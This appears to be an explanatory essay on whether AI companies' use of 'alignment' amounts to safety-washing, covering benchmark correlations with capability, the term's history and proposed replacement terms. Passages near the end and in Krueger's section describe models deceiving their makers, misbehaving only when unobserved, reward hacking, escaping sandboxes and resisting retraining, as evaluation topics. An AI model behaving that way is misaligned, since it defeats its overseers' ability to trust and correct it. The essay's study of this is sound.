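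In the argument over the fellowship, a defender of Anthropic's researchers said that if they were knowingly safety-washing, some would have quit and said so, and that none had, as far as the defender knew. The critic, who thought they were safety-washing, claimed to have talked to people who had worked closely with the company and shared this view, but who kept quiet partly because of nondisclosure agreements. The critic added that few insiders had complained publicly about the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, although many knew it was reckless. Outsiders can't check these private conversations, and silence is weak evidence for either side.

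Showing self-deception requires different evidence, such as mistakes that consistently favor the employer or arguments that change whenever the company's plans do. The fullest attempt to show it is *What just happened?*, an essay by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021. It argues that anyone at an AI company could imagine some future in which their work made AI safer, and that money, status and the wish to matter led people toward the futures that suited them.

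One of its examples is WebGPT, a system that let OpenAI's models browse the internet. As the writer remembers it, a colleague justified this as alignment work by saying that a model able to look things up would be more honest. WebGPT became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. Another example is the "overhang" argument, which holds that if people neglect an easy source of progress now, they will exploit it all at once later, so it is safer to use it up gradually. Researchers made this argument about better algorithms, investment, and public understanding of what AI can do. Each time, they assumed that something else would limit the overall pace. The writer objects that if safety researchers find a reason to speed up every input, nothing is left to limit that pace.

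Motivated reasoning would look like this, but so could honest error. The essay's own account of RLHF shows how hard they are to tell apart. Christiano has argued that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it only on good sample conversations, so RLHF did little to accelerate the field. The essay replies that labelers preferred a small InstructGPT model to one over 100 times its size that had been fine-tuned on demonstrations. But Ouyang and colleagues reported that result for GPT-3 itself, without that fine-tuning, so it doesn't settle whether demonstrations alone would have been enough. The essay criticizes convenient reasoning, and this error favored its own case, but nobody would conclude from it that the writer was dishonest.

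The writer's evidence about their own behavior is more persuasive. The writer reread an early post on the subject and found that they had voted strongly against it years before. They thought they had done so because they feared the alignment community would alienate OpenAI. This is only one person's recollection, but it is direct testimony that a company's power affected a researcher's judgment.

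The dispute over the fellowship was also about incentives. The critic said that anyone would be suspicious of "cigarette safety" researchers at a tobacco company, and that billions of dollars create a similar pressure at AI companies. The defender answered that the senior researchers in question had come from a movement worried about AI, whereas tobacco scientists had not come from one worried about cigarettes. The defender added that "they are wrong" was a simpler explanation than "they are wrong because of their incentives". Comparing forecasts would be a fairer test, but neither participant did so. If researchers at AI companies had erred in their employers' favor more often than equally informed outsiders, that would be good evidence of bias.

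Some critics look at spending instead. *fighting scope and frame control from the frontier labs* argues that the major labs devote very few resources to preventing misalignment, and that this undermines their rhetoric. A large gap between rhetoric and spending would matter, but it could reflect lying, self-deception, or a shortage of promising projects to fund.

A charge of mislabeling is easier to test than one of lying or self-deception, because it doesn't depend on what a researcher privately believed. A critic has to show what people will take the label to mean and that the work doesn't match it. The most developed criticisms of commercial alignment are of this kind, although they often also include suspicions about motives.

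### A suspiciously good fit

Jessica Dai made the best-known argument from commercial interest in *The Artificiality of Alignment*, published in The Gradient in 2023. She wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic may be doing research and may even be building superintelligence, but are undeniably also building products. She described RLHF, along with Anthropic's version in which an AI does the judging, as almost exactly tailored to making better products, and compared it to the focus groups companies have long used in design and marketing.

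Dai gave two reasons for doubting that the same methods would prevent a catastrophe. First, it is easier to choose values that make a product generally useful than values that would prevent extreme harm, and easier to average people's opinions than to deal seriously with their disagreements. Second, the training rewards an assistant for sounding good. Some of the principles Anthropic used to train Claude were about which answer "indicates" or "implies" that the AI has good goals. When Dai asked ChatGPT and Claude to describe a female Asian student whose name started with M, they produced "Mei Ling" and "Mei Chen", both shy, studious and struggling with their parents' high expectations.

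The test with the students only partly supports her. It shows that a model can avoid slurs and still rely on stereotypes. But the stereotypes appeared in the answers, so the training had only partly fixed the models' visible behavior, rather than hiding something worse behind good behavior. Her point about the wording of the principles is stronger, because such training, like InstructGPT's, rewards the text and not any goals behind it.

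Dai found it "a bit too coincidental" that the major directions in alignment research were so well suited to building better products. The coincidence is real, but it has an innocent explanation: under Christiano's definition, an aligned AI tries to do what its operator wants, and customers will pay for that. Many safety features, such as good brakes on a car, also attract buyers without being only marketing. A technique's usefulness to customers therefore does not show that it is useless for safety.

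Selection explains much of the rest. When companies pay for research, work that improves their products will attract more staff and computing power, even if every researcher is sincere. The most prominent alignment methods will be commercially useful ones, whether or not they are the best for safety. Dai's sample also leans toward commercially useful methods, because she excluded interpretability (the study of how models work internally), robustness and monitoring, which she considered substantively different from training models on values. Interpretability in particular is much less obviously designed to please customers.

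Dai's argument still supports the more limited point that profitable training is weak evidence of a company's concern for safety. Her own conclusions were close to this. She accepted that the companies might manage both to build products and to prevent long-term harm, but thought their incentives made it quite plausible that they wouldn't. She did not ask them to stop or say that their methods would never help.

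### Six problems with one name

Peli Grietzer and TJ, who were then at the nonprofit AI Objectives Institute, offered a diagnosis in February 2024 that depends much less on motives. They listed six problems, each of which some people concerned with AI risk call "the alignment problem":

- preventing AI agents that develop goals of their own from taking over
- making an AI's reasoning intelligible to people
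- making AIs good at solving problems as a user or designer specifies them
- ensuring that AI strengthens people's control over their lives instead of eroding it
- getting advanced AI agents to learn what humans value
- ensuring that AI leads to good outcomes for society in the long run.

Someone could solve one of these problems without solving the others. An assistant that reliably does what its user specifies could still help a tyrant, and a worldwide ban on advanced AI might prevent a takeover without making any system reliable. Grietzer and TJ argued that anyone who treats one of these problems as *the* alignment problem is relying on a theory of how it relates to the rest, and that the shared name hides this theory.

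In their view, much of the dispute over safety-washing arises because many mainstream AI researchers identify alignment with steady progress on task reliability, while researchers who worry mainly about AI takeover dismiss such work as capability research with a safety label. To move the debate forward, each side would have to say how it thinks progress on reliability affects the risk of a takeover.

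The labs gave a version of their theory when they argued for practicing on current models first. One skeptic might expect this practice not to help against a system that deceives its testers. Another might think reliability makes matters worse, because businesses and governments will hand more power to a system that seems dependable. All three are predictions about what happens as models become more capable, so people can debate them without accusing each other of bad faith.

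One reader of the essay combined two of these views. The reader argued that reliability helps, because an AI prone to disobeying its users or twisting their orders would probably also fail to respect human values more broadly. But it isn't enough, because a reliable AI in the hands of a bad person could still cause human extinction. Someone who holds this view can consistently count reliability training as safety work and object to a company that presents it as the solution.

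The diagnosis covers only some of what critics complain about, because it assumes that both sides have a theory and would be willing to state it. A company that uses "alignment" only because it sounds responsible has no such theory to state.

### Measuring the overlap with capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to replace this kind of argument with measurement. They used "safetywashing" to mean misrepresenting improvements in capability as progress on safety, and asked how often the standard tests would allow it. If models that are better at mathematics and general knowledge also score higher on a "safety" test, a company can raise its safety score just by building a larger model.

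They first gave each model a single score for general capability. They collected results on 12 ordinary tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics and put them in a table, $B$, with a row for each model and a column for each test. They rescaled every column to have an average of 0 and the same spread, so that no test counted for more because of its units. A standard technique called principal component analysis then found the set of weights, $\text{PC}_1$, under which the models' weighted totals differ the most. The capability score of model $i$ is its weighted total:

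$$\text{Capability score}_i = (B \cdot \text{PC}_1)_i$$

Across the 26 chat models in the main analysis, this one number accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the 12 tests. Its values ranged from −7.56 for a very small Qwen model to 4.85 for a large Mistral model.

For each safety test, the team then calculated a Spearman correlation, which compares how two measures rank the same models. It is 100 percent if the rankings are identical and −100 percent if one is the reverse of the other. With four models, swapping the top two gives 80 percent. The team also correlated the safety scores with the computation used in training, where they could find or estimate it. The table shows some of the results, with every test scored so that higher means safer.

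| Test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability | Correlation with computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (alignment) | A judge model, standing in for people, rates the answers highly | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot Arena (alignment) | Visitors to a website prefer the answers | 62.1% | 61.5% |
| ETHICS | The model recognizes everyday moral judgments | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids popular misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
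| CrowS-Pairs | It shows less stereotyping | 28.5% | 2.8% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | It resists attempts to get around its refusals | −31.4% | −15.2% |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the answer the user favors | −66.8% | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | It knows less that could help someone make a biological weapon | −87.5% | −91.1% |

For comparison, the correlation between two capability tests averaged 67.5 percent. By that standard, the two "alignment" tests look much like capability tests. Around half of the safety tests that Ren and colleagues examined correlated closely with capability. The correlation varied widely among the rest, and models got worse at resisting sycophancy as they became more capable.

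The clearest example of how a label can mislead involves calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. A common measure, the Brier score, had a correlation of 95.5 percent with accuracy among chat models. Another measure, the root mean square calibration error, had a correlation of only 20.1 percent. Ren and colleagues explained the difference by splitting the Brier score into two parts:

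$$\text{Brier score} = E_c\big[(p_c - c)^2\big] + E_c\big[p_c(1-p_c)\big]$$

Here $c$ is the model's stated confidence, $p_c$ is how often it is right when it states that confidence, and $E_c$ is the average over its answers. Only the first part measures calibration. Suppose one model's stated confidence is always 70 percent and it is right 70 percent of the time, while another's is always 95 percent and it is right 95 percent of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the first part is zero for each. The second part is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for the weaker model and 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 for the stronger one. Lower is better, so the stronger model appears better calibrated when it is only right more often.

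Ren and colleagues also found developers relying on a test of this kind. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes questions whose text gives enough information to answer them. Its creators presented these as a comparison for the ambiguous questions that reveal bias. Scores on this part had a 76.8 percent correlation with capability, yet Google DeepMind and other prominent developers reported them as a safety result. Critics can show that this is mislabeling without knowing the developers' motives.

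The team suggested three ways safety-washing comes about: people assume that whatever a safety team or a famous safety researcher publishes is about safety, companies report flattering numbers to improve their image, and researchers describe their work in terms that funders like. Only the second clearly involves a company's public relations, and none requires a deliberate lie.

### What a high correlation proves

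When a benchmark's scores correlate highly with capability, a better score is not by itself evidence of progress on safety beyond what capability brings anyway. The property it measures may still be important, since people have good reason to want truthful models even if larger models are more truthful. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a summary of the work for alignment researchers, argues that such properties will probably improve without special effort, so safety researchers should concentrate on those that won't.

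The correlation also doesn't show what causes what. A reader of the summary pointed out that more capable models tend to come out later, when developers have more safety techniques to apply, which could produce the same result. One of the researchers agreed that the correlations are not causal and depend on the choice of models and capability tests, but defended them as a practical starting point for finding the problems that will persist as models grow.

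The results are even weaker evidence about whether post-training deserves to be called alignment. Every model in the main analysis had already had some post-training, so the correlations describe differences among chat models, not what post-training did to any of them. Capability can largely determine how chat models rank against each other even if post-training greatly improved all of them, so the results are compatible with labelers' strong preference for InstructGPT over GPT-3 models of the same size. Ren and colleagues did, however, report that some of the best base models beat many chat models on MT-Bench, which shows that a model can score well on the test without any alignment training.

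They knew that researchers could avoid the problem by testing one model before and after a change. They doubted that such a norm would last, because once a score becomes popular, developers are under pressure to raise it by whatever means work. They preferred tests designed to remove the influence of capability, like the second calibration measure.

The results also don't show that larger models will solve the problems that the term "alignment" was first used to describe. Ren and colleagues wrote that if those problems persist as models become more capable, then current alignment tests fail to capture them. The correlation would then be a reason to distrust the tests. In their conclusion, they went much further and called alignment theory a counterproductive guide to machine-learning research. In the summary, they limited this criticism to abstract arguments that try to predict how deep learning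 will behave, and credited earlier theory with useful ideas such as corrigibility.

### Later measurements

Later studies confirm that some safety labels mislead, but they also make it harder to divide tests into real and washed. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 tests and analyzed the 48 tests that gave usable rankings. Tests labeled as measuring ethics, bias, privacy or unsafe behavior tended to agree more with capability tests than with others of their own kind. The accuracy score from BBQ was again closer to reasoning than to bias. In one example question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model may answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias score that companies report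 when they release a model.

A weak correlation with capability doesn't make a test a good measure of safety either. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused data from Ren and colleagues to compare the tests they had found to be weakly correlated with capability. Apart from three jailbreak tests, many of them also correlated only weakly with each other, so they weren't all measuring the same thing.

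How strongly a safety test's scores correlate with general capability can also depend on the scoring method and the choice of models. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined R-Judge, which asks a model whether a record of an AI agent's actions is unsafe. Across 20 models, scores that gave equal weight to safe and unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71 with general knowledge. Scores that counted only how often a model recognized safe records as safe had a correlation of 0.16, down from 0.85 when the team had tested only nine models. Ren and colleagues used 26 chat models, so their finding that some correlations are large is probably more trustworthy than the exact values.

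*PropensityBench* (2025) comes closer to what the critics had asked for. It measures models' tendency to choose dangerous options, and its safety scores correlated only weakly with general capability, at about 0.10. It measured capability by each model's rating on LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena. Ren and colleagues had found that researchers in 2024 were using votes from the same site to measure alignment.

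### No agreed measure of the real thing

A reader of the January 2023 essay raised an objection that applies to most of this criticism. People can compare a company's advertisements with its measured carbon emissions or its treatment of animals. Nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety, so outsiders can't measure how far a company falls short of it. The reader feared that the term "safety-washing" would be used against anyone who disagreed with the speaker about the best approach. The reader also thought that making current models unbiased was highly relevant to making future ones harmless.

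The essayist called this a good point but doubted that people agree so well about climate policy or humane farming. The essayist also distinguished three researchers who might do identical work on bias: one hopes to learn how to prevent a catastrophe, one cares about bias itself, and one finds preventing catastrophe too hard and works on bias because it is feasible. The essayist thought only the third was likely to cause confusion by calling the work "AI safety". The reader added a fourth, who has considered the arguments about extinction, finds them flimsy, and can call work on the harms of existing systems "AI safety" with complete sincerity.

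The objection that experts disagree about how to measure safety has little force against an accusation of lying. If a company's staff believed that a model was dangerous and told customers it was safe, they lied, however safety should be measured. The objection is much more damaging to an accusation of self-deception, because a critic who says that incentives biased someone's judgment needs some idea of what that person would have concluded without that bias.

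Several groups have tried to supply an outside standard. The Future of Life Institute grades companies on safety, and Axios reports that in 2026 Anthropic came first with a C+, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. The grades make companies easier to compare but depend on one organization's view of what matters. Anthropic has given the evaluator METR access to its internal tools and, according to Neely, cannot veto what METR publishes, although it can require redactions in predefined categories. Researchers working with Dan Hendrycks, a co-author of the paper by Ren and colleagues, had earlier proposed a questionnaire asking people who say their work reduces existential risk to explain how. A skeptic predicted that researchers would treat it as a formality, and that it would increase safety-washing by encouraging people with nothing to say about safety to say something. A supporter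 replied that a specific written claim at least gives critics something to refute.

Critics can often show mislabeling without an overall measure of safety. For example, the Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration, and a question about Maria and John at the gym tests reasoning as well as prejudice. Similarly, when a company says its new model is "more aligned" because visitors to a website preferred its answers, people can ask whether a model with no alignment training would also have won those votes.

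## Was the word taken from its first users, and what could replace it?

Some people who fear that AI will cause human extinction claim a kind of ownership of the word "alignment". They say it was their word for the field's hardest problem and that companies attached it to an easier one. A critic can show that the label misleads readers without making this claim.

### The complaint

Yudkowsky has complained that the word's meaning has drifted, and his own standard for success shows how far. He has written that people, using the techniques they have, are not on course to build a powerful AI that leaves anyone alive. He doesn't care what method they use to change this, and he wrote that "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment".

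One writer, following Yudkowsky, called a highly capable AI "safe" if deploying it carries no more than a 50 percent chance of killing over a billion people. This threshold applies only to an AI strong enough to end the danger from other AIs, and the writer thought that anyone who got the risk that low for such a system could easily lower it further.

By this standard, whether an AI is courteous or insults its users does not settle whether it is aligned, so teaching an assistant to be courteous is not an easy first part of Yudkowsky's problem. Once companies sell "aligned" assistants, people who say that nobody knows how to align an AI sound plainly wrong, so they lose the shortest way to state their fear.

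Yudkowsky also worried about how the word would affect recruits, according to an account someone on MIRI's side wrote after a brief conversation with him. If "alignment" means getting an AI to do what a particular person or company wants, idealistic newcomers may conclude that serious researchers work on making AI useful to powerful people, and that anyone hoping to benefit the world should look elsewhere.

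The word's history gives the complaint some support. One person who looked into it concluded that nearly every current use, including those at OpenAI and DeepMind, descends at least partly from MIRI's. But MIRI had made the word easy for others to reuse with their own meanings. The institute wanted to replace "Friendly AI" partly because "Friendly" made the problem sound as if it were only about giving a machine good values, and someone involved recalls that a "generic and low-content word" seemed desirable.

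The word "alignment" also had a history outside AI. *Interpersonal and socio-cultural alignment*, a 2025 post on the linguistics blog Language Log, credits Yudkowsky's circle with applying the word to AI. It adds that sociologists had established an almost exactly parallel usage decades earlier, citing "Aligning actions", a 1976 paper by Randall Stokes and John Hewitt.

### Christiano's reply

About six years after adopting the word, Christiano replied to a commenter who had written that the goal of alignment is that AI does not kill everyone. He said the word had never meant this, and that Russell's value alignment, MIRI's "beneficial goals", Bostrom's control problem and his own intent alignment were all broader. A superintelligent AI that embezzled from its owner and hurt nobody else would fail all four.

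Christiano was harshest about Yudkowsky's outcome sense, which he called "an absolutely terrible definition". If alignment is whatever makes advanced AI turn out well, people have to decide what would do that before they can say what counts as alignment. Someone can then name the field after everything that matters and argue that the problem they already work on is what matters. In another discussion, he said this definition could include work on AI ethics, a fairer distribution of AI's benefits, and even making AI more capable, if that would improve the outcome. He thought people who defined the word so loosely had no right to complain when others used it loosely. He blamed the confusion on a community that was bad at defining its terms, rather than on anyone corrupting a clear one.

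The commenter accepted that "alignment" had never referred only to existential risk, but maintained that most talk of alignment on LessWrong had been about it. By the commenter's account, people there said "the alignment problem", in the singular, because they agreed that one problem mattered far more than, say, getting an AI to refuse to explain how to make drugs. The commenter also noted that when Bostrom wrote of an AI harming its makers' interests, he meant existential risk, not things like gender bias. The commenter then replaced the original claim with a narrower one, that some of what OpenAI calls alignment is not alignment. The example was getting GPT to understand and follow instructions, which Christiano split into a capability part and an alignment part.

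Christiano agreed that Bostrom's control problem was only about superintelligence. But in that case, he said, nobody was doing control research yet, unless work on present systems counted because it would help later. Whether it will help is disputed, and no definition can settle that. He told the commenter to use the word however they liked and to expect continuing confusion, and he called this "a lame thing to get angry at labs about".

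Christiano was defending work he had helped to do, but the writings of 2014 to 2018 support his account of the history. The charge of theft is also weak because several of the people who first applied the word to commercial models, including Christiano, were established alignment researchers and colleagues of the people they supposedly took it from.

His argument about Yudkowsky's definition proves less than he thought. Yudkowsky was loose about which methods count, but he limited the subject to "sufficiently advanced" machines, and MIRI's 2014 definition covered only systems smarter than people. Someone who had learned the word from either source had good reason to be surprised when OpenAI applied it to a model that wrote advertising copy. But Russell had applied it to much simpler software, as had Leike and colleagues, so their readers had no such reason. The commenter's smaller claim is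 therefore reasonable, though how much of OpenAI's work it excludes depends on which early definition a person starts from. A company that uses the word today without saying what it means still can't excuse that by pointing to the word's vague past.

### Krueger's note

David Krueger tried to sort out the vocabulary in a short note in 2023. He found that people mostly used "AI alignment" in three ways:

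- getting AI systems to do what people want
- getting AI systems to *try* to do what people want
- the community of people working to keep AI from causing human extinction, which had earlier called its subject "AI safety".

Krueger wanted to reserve "alignment" for intent alignment, which concerns what an AI is trying to do. He wrote that if the word means getting AI to do what people want, others will ask whether most AI research isn't already about that. Someone in the discussion suggested that getting AI to do what people want needed no name beyond "AI engineering", and that machine-learning researchers find it ridiculous when people worried about extinction act as if nobody else cares whether systems work as intended.

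Using "alignment" for the whole effort to prevent extinction has a different fault, because it suggests that intent alignment is the only way to reduce the danger. Krueger also argues that a small gain in intent alignment doesn't necessarily bring a fully aligned system much closer, a point one reader praised. For example, developers might raise the share of instructions an assistant follows from 95% to 99% and still not know what it would do if it could seize power.

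Three years later, in *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, Krueger added reasons why even complete success at alignment might not prevent catastrophe. Developers would still have to choose whose intentions or values an AI serves, and competition might determine that choice. AI systems could faithfully serve companies that pursue profit and don't fundamentally care about people, a danger he and his co-authors call gradual disempowerment. A small group could also use obedient AI to stage a coup. Krueger argues that anyone who uses one word for both aligning AI and preventing catastrophe is assuming that such problems won't arise.

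The 2023 note also restarted an old argument about who had caused the confusion. One participant blamed Christiano for narrowing, probably unintentionally, a word that people already used broadly, and wanted everyone to return to the original meaning. Christiano at first thought that Yudkowsky's broad definition was more recent than his own use of the word. The participant had a screenshot of the definition from January 2017, and Christiano admitted that he had misread the date. But he pointed to a 2016 talk in which Yudkowsky introduced alignment by asking how to fix a robot whose goals don't match ours, which sounds much narrower. Christiano granted that "some people used it more broadly" at first, but not that the word clearly had a broader meaning.

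The charge against Christiano has some merit, because his definition sets no minimum on how powerful an AI must be, which made it easy for OpenAI to borrow for Codex. But returning to the broad sense would hardly have stopped the companies from using the word, since they argued that practice on current models would help with advanced ones later. Anyone who believes that can call the practice alignment research under Yudkowsky's definition.

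### Naming the danger

Yudkowsky proposed replacing both "AI safety" and "AI alignment" with "AI notkilleveryoneism", which separates preventing extinction from everything else people might want from AI. MIRI (2023) used the term in a March post on its website about a class of "AI notkilleveryoneism (alignment) problem". Christiano called the proposal amusing and was sympathetic to it, but he would have applied the term only to the risk that an AI deliberately kills everyone.

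The new name did not catch on widely. One objection was that people should use it only if they were confident that a misaligned AI would kill literally everyone, rather than, for example, take power and leave survivors. A critic of the movement complained that its members disowned the old names but hadn't adopted the new one, which left no acceptable way to refer to people who were spending tens of millions of dollars a year on political advocacy. The name also sounds like a joke, which makes it awkward in a job title or a bill. This keeps marketing departments from adopting it, but also puts off many of the people it was meant for.

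"Existential safety", which Krueger prefers, is more formal. It covers any work that makes an extinction-level catastrophe less likely, whatever the method. Krueger says people promoted it because "AI safety" had become too broad. He would use it for the overall problem and the community, and have researchers describe their technical work in more specific terms. Others pointed out that people tend to shorten the phrase to "AI safety", which often meant self-driving cars, and that "existential" is misleading if taken literally, because specialists use it for futures in which humanity survives but loses most of its potential.

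Some specialists favor the term. One forum contributor judged a version of it the most popular fairly unambiguous name for the goal of getting through the arrival of human-level AI safely. The term also marks a difference between researchers. When Krueger became a founding research director at the UK government's AI safety institute, the other research director, Yarin Gal, described himself as an AI safety researcher but not an AI existential safety researcher.

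OpenAI took the opposite approach when it named a team Superalignment. The company kept "alignment" for the models it was selling and added a prefix for systems smarter than people. The team closed, but the term is still in use. In his 2026 essay, Krueger uses it as the heading for a widely shared concern that today's methods will fail as AI becomes more intelligent. A smarter system may behave well only to deceive its makers. Companies also plan to have AI build its own successors, which could work so differently that they need completely different techniques.

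The term "superalignment" is useful because it implies that making a chatbot polite does not solve the problem that "alignment" originally referred to. The prefix is less helpful because it suggests that the solution is more of the same post-training, which Krueger worries may stop working.

### Splitting the word

Another approach is to name the parts of alignment separately. A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum proposed "aimability" for getting an AI to do what its developer, owner or user intends, whether good or bad, and "goalcraft" for working out which goals would lead to the best outcomes. An assistant that writes the fraudster's messages does well on aimability but fails on goalcraft. Respondents to the writer's Twitter polls split about evenly on whether alignment meant making AI "good" or making it "aimable". The writer compared combining the two to putting engine designers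 and the makers of satellite navigation into one field called "Gud Car Studies".

The proposal was partly about where researchers put their effort. They can measure and publish progress on aimability, so the writer expected them to drift toward it and leave the choice of goals to whoever was least scrupulous. But a goal is harder to separate from its pursuit than the engine is from the navigation system. Christiano counted clarifying the meaning of "what the operator wants" as part of the alignment problem. If a man tells an AI to keep his elderly mother comfortable, nobody can aim the AI at that wish without deciding whether her comfort matters more than her independence. MIRI was already using "aimable" in a similar sense, but neither of the proposed terms appears in Krueger's 2026 essay on how people use "alignment", and there is little sign that they became standard.

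The account from MIRI's side proposed distinguishing three efforts. Intent alignment would keep its name. A second effort would aim to get an AI to do a few very difficult tasks safely, to end the period in which someone else's AI could destroy the world. MIRI's stand-in for such a task was to make two strawberries identical down to their cells without causing anything strange or disruptive. The most ambitious effort would have an AI work out what everyone's preferences would become under a reasonable process of reflection, combine them fairly, and use the result to make the future good. The account said the last two needed better names than "strawberry problem" and "CEV-style" alignment (CEV is Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition"). A reader objected to the second aim itself, saying that an AI built to end the danger by force would be "a superintelligent weapon system".

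"Behavioural alignment" would be the most accurate of the proposed names for the training that companies do. A reader of Krueger's note pointed out that a team including Geoffrey Irving had used the term to mean getting an AI to do what people want, as distinct from getting it to try to do what they want. That meaning fits RLHF, which rewards answers and not motives. But the phrase is already ambiguous, since other researchers use it to mean how closely a model's behavior matches that of people.

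### Judging research by its properties

In *Defining alignment research*, Ngo proposed a different solution, which was to define the research rather than the adjective. He thought "alignment" and "capability" make more sense as properties of an AI than as labels for research. Researchers can rarely predict what a discovery will be good for. RLHF, for example, made language models both more obedient and better at carrying out tasks coherently. Researchers also disagree about which effects are desirable. Much machine learning work, which Ngo called applications research, improves performance on narrow tasks, so it fits neither category for someone concerned with very general AI.

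Ngo replaced the question of effects with two others. The first is whether the research deals with a model's average behavior or its worst, since a dangerous model might misbehave rarely and only when it predicts it won't be caught. The second is whether the research tries to make a system work, describe its behavior, or understand its "cognition", meaning the internal processes that produce the behavior. He compared machine learning to psychology in the 1950s, when many researchers studied only how rewards and punishments shape behavior and regarded the study of mental states as unscientific. The table puts his examples in plain language.

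| | Average behavior | Fairly bad cases | Worst cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Making systems work** | Building larger models | RLHF | Making models resist inputs designed to trick them |
| **Studying behavior** | Studying how training algorithms perform | Helping people supervise models that know more than they do | Keeping a model from doing harm even if it is hostile |
| **Studying cognition** | Finding human concepts inside a model | Working out a model's internal mechanisms | Developing a mathematical theory of agents |

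Ngo uses "alignment research" for work near the bottom right corner and "capabilities research" for work near the top left. He places RLHF one step from the capabilities corner and three from the alignment corner, although he stresses that the exact placement of each field is subjective. By his definition, the training that made "alignment" a commercial term is therefore closer to capabilities research. The definition doesn't depend on who did the work or what they hoped for, so it avoids arguments about sincerity. Another forum contributor thought ignoring motives was a mistake, because researchers usually state them, which makes them easier to judge than the work.

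One reader broadly agreed but preferred to ask whether a method is robust or fragile. A fragile method is good enough if developers can fix each failure and try again, but they need a robust one if a single failure would be unacceptable. The reader also wanted work precise enough to state mathematically, and research that explains people as well as machines, since people are often unsure what they want an AI to do. All of this helps in choosing what to fund. It is less help to someone reading a company's announcement, because it classifies research and doesn't establish whether the model on sale is aligned. Ngo later called the essay underrated, which suggests that the field had not adopted his definition.

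### Popular words get diluted

A skeptic in the discussion of Krueger's note doubted that any new word would help. The skeptic argued that people who want a mainstream term that reliably refers to catastrophic risk must first make the idea of catastrophic risk mainstream, and should expect the term to lose precision in the meantime. Even "catastrophic risk" might come to include accidents that kill dozens of people.

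The field's history partly supports this objection. Krueger recalls that people adopted "AI safety" around 2015 to make concern about extinction respectable, by grouping it with subjects such as preventing self-driving car crashes. This made the phrase vaguer. In his 2021 doctoral thesis, he wrote that "alignment" was now more popular and more specific to existential safety. Some years later, a researcher told him, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff", and Krueger thought the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier. Since then, he says, the Trump administration and technology interests have associated "AI safety" with "wokeness" to dismiss it, and some people have switched to "AI security".

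Even careful users of these terms sometimes change what they mean by them. In 2023, Krueger used "intent alignment" to mean that an AI tries to do what people want. In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, he explains the same phrase as "the AI behaves as intended", although elsewhere in the essay he says that alignment is only about what an AI wants.

Commercial incentives, as well as popularity, help explain what happened to "alignment". Companies could apply the word to their products because customers will pay for an assistant that does what they want. A company gains little by advertising that its chatbot hasn't caused human extinction. It may therefore help people choosing a new term to ask who would profit from using it loosely.

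### What should "AI safety" mean?

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) think it is a mistake to try to reserve a word for catastrophe. They propose that a project belongs to AI safety if it is "aimed at preventing or reducing harms from AI systems' development and deployment". This definition includes work on bias, privacy, surveillance and economic harm as well as terrorism and AI that escapes control.

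They distinguish the concept people believe they are using from the one they actually use. Many AI safety researchers would probably accept the broad definition if they saw it. But in practice, they often treat research on bias or misinformation as marginal and concentrate on catastrophes from future systems, or think of their field as a branch of safety engineering.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini use conceptual engineering, a method in which philosophers ask what concept it would be best for people to have. They do not try to settle the matter by asking who used the phrase first. The choice of concept matters because a field's boundaries affect what its members read, who gets funding and whom governments consult as experts. They argue that the broad definition shows how research on present and future harms is connected, and lets people judge each effort to reduce harm on its merits. They want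 researchers of both kinds to have a voice when politicians discuss AI safety.

The philosophers' proposal would resolve part of the quarrel over chatbots. A team that makes an assistant less prejudiced could call this AI safety without suggesting that it helps prevent extinction. The proposal also fits ordinary speech better than the 50 percent threshold does. One forum contributor asked whether anyone would call an AI safe if it could never conquer humanity but killed thousands of people every year. Usage in other fields supports the proposal less clearly. Another contributor noted that "nuclear weapons safety" does not cover a deliberate, authorized launch, and defined AI safety in the same way. By that definition, it would not be a safety failure if a murderer used an obedient AI to kill everyone. The philosophers' definition clearly includes research on preventing that murder.

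Because the definition uses the words "aimed at", it arguably excludes safety training that a company does only to avoid bad publicity, which brings back the problem of motives. The definition also leaves Yudkowsky without a short name for the problem he considers unsolved. He could call it preventing human extinction, which is longer than "alignment" but much less likely to be mistaken for a product feature.

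## What do developers measure when they call a model aligned?

Developers still call their models "aligned", usually in a launch announcement or in the model's system card, a long report on how they tested it. When OpenAI called InstructGPT "more aligned" in 2022, its evidence was labelers' preferences and scores for truthfulness and toxicity, all based on text written for a person to read. Developers now also sell models as agents, which can use software and the internet for hours without anyone checking each step, so many newer tests measure the actions a model takes.

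### What the tests cover

In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2, along with Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same model with stricter safeguards against misuse. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, went through the system card section by section. The topics under alignment include:

- reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task
- what the model does when a task is impossible
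- whether it breaks out of a sandbox, a computing environment that is supposed to be sealed off
- whether it publishes harmful software to public registries
- honesty, and bias in its own favor
- whether it tries to protect its goals from further training.

Harmlessness, which Anthropic made part of its definition of an aligned assistant in 2021, now shares a separate chapter with the safeguards.

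The concerns of 2022 still appear in alignment results. In its card for Sonnet 5, a smaller model, Anthropic's summary of these results covered false statements, flattery of the user and "wet blanket" replies, alongside resistance to misuse and "self-initiated risky behavior". A model can therefore score worse on alignment for praising a user's bad poem or for taking a dangerous step that nobody asked for.

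The word "alignment" now covers both polite answers and unsupervised conduct, and unsupervised conduct is close to what worried the word's first users. In 2018, Leike and colleagues already listed agents that break out of containment among their concerns. But developers have not returned to the earlier standard of proof. Their cards rely mostly on tests, which Soares and Fallenstein thought insufficient.

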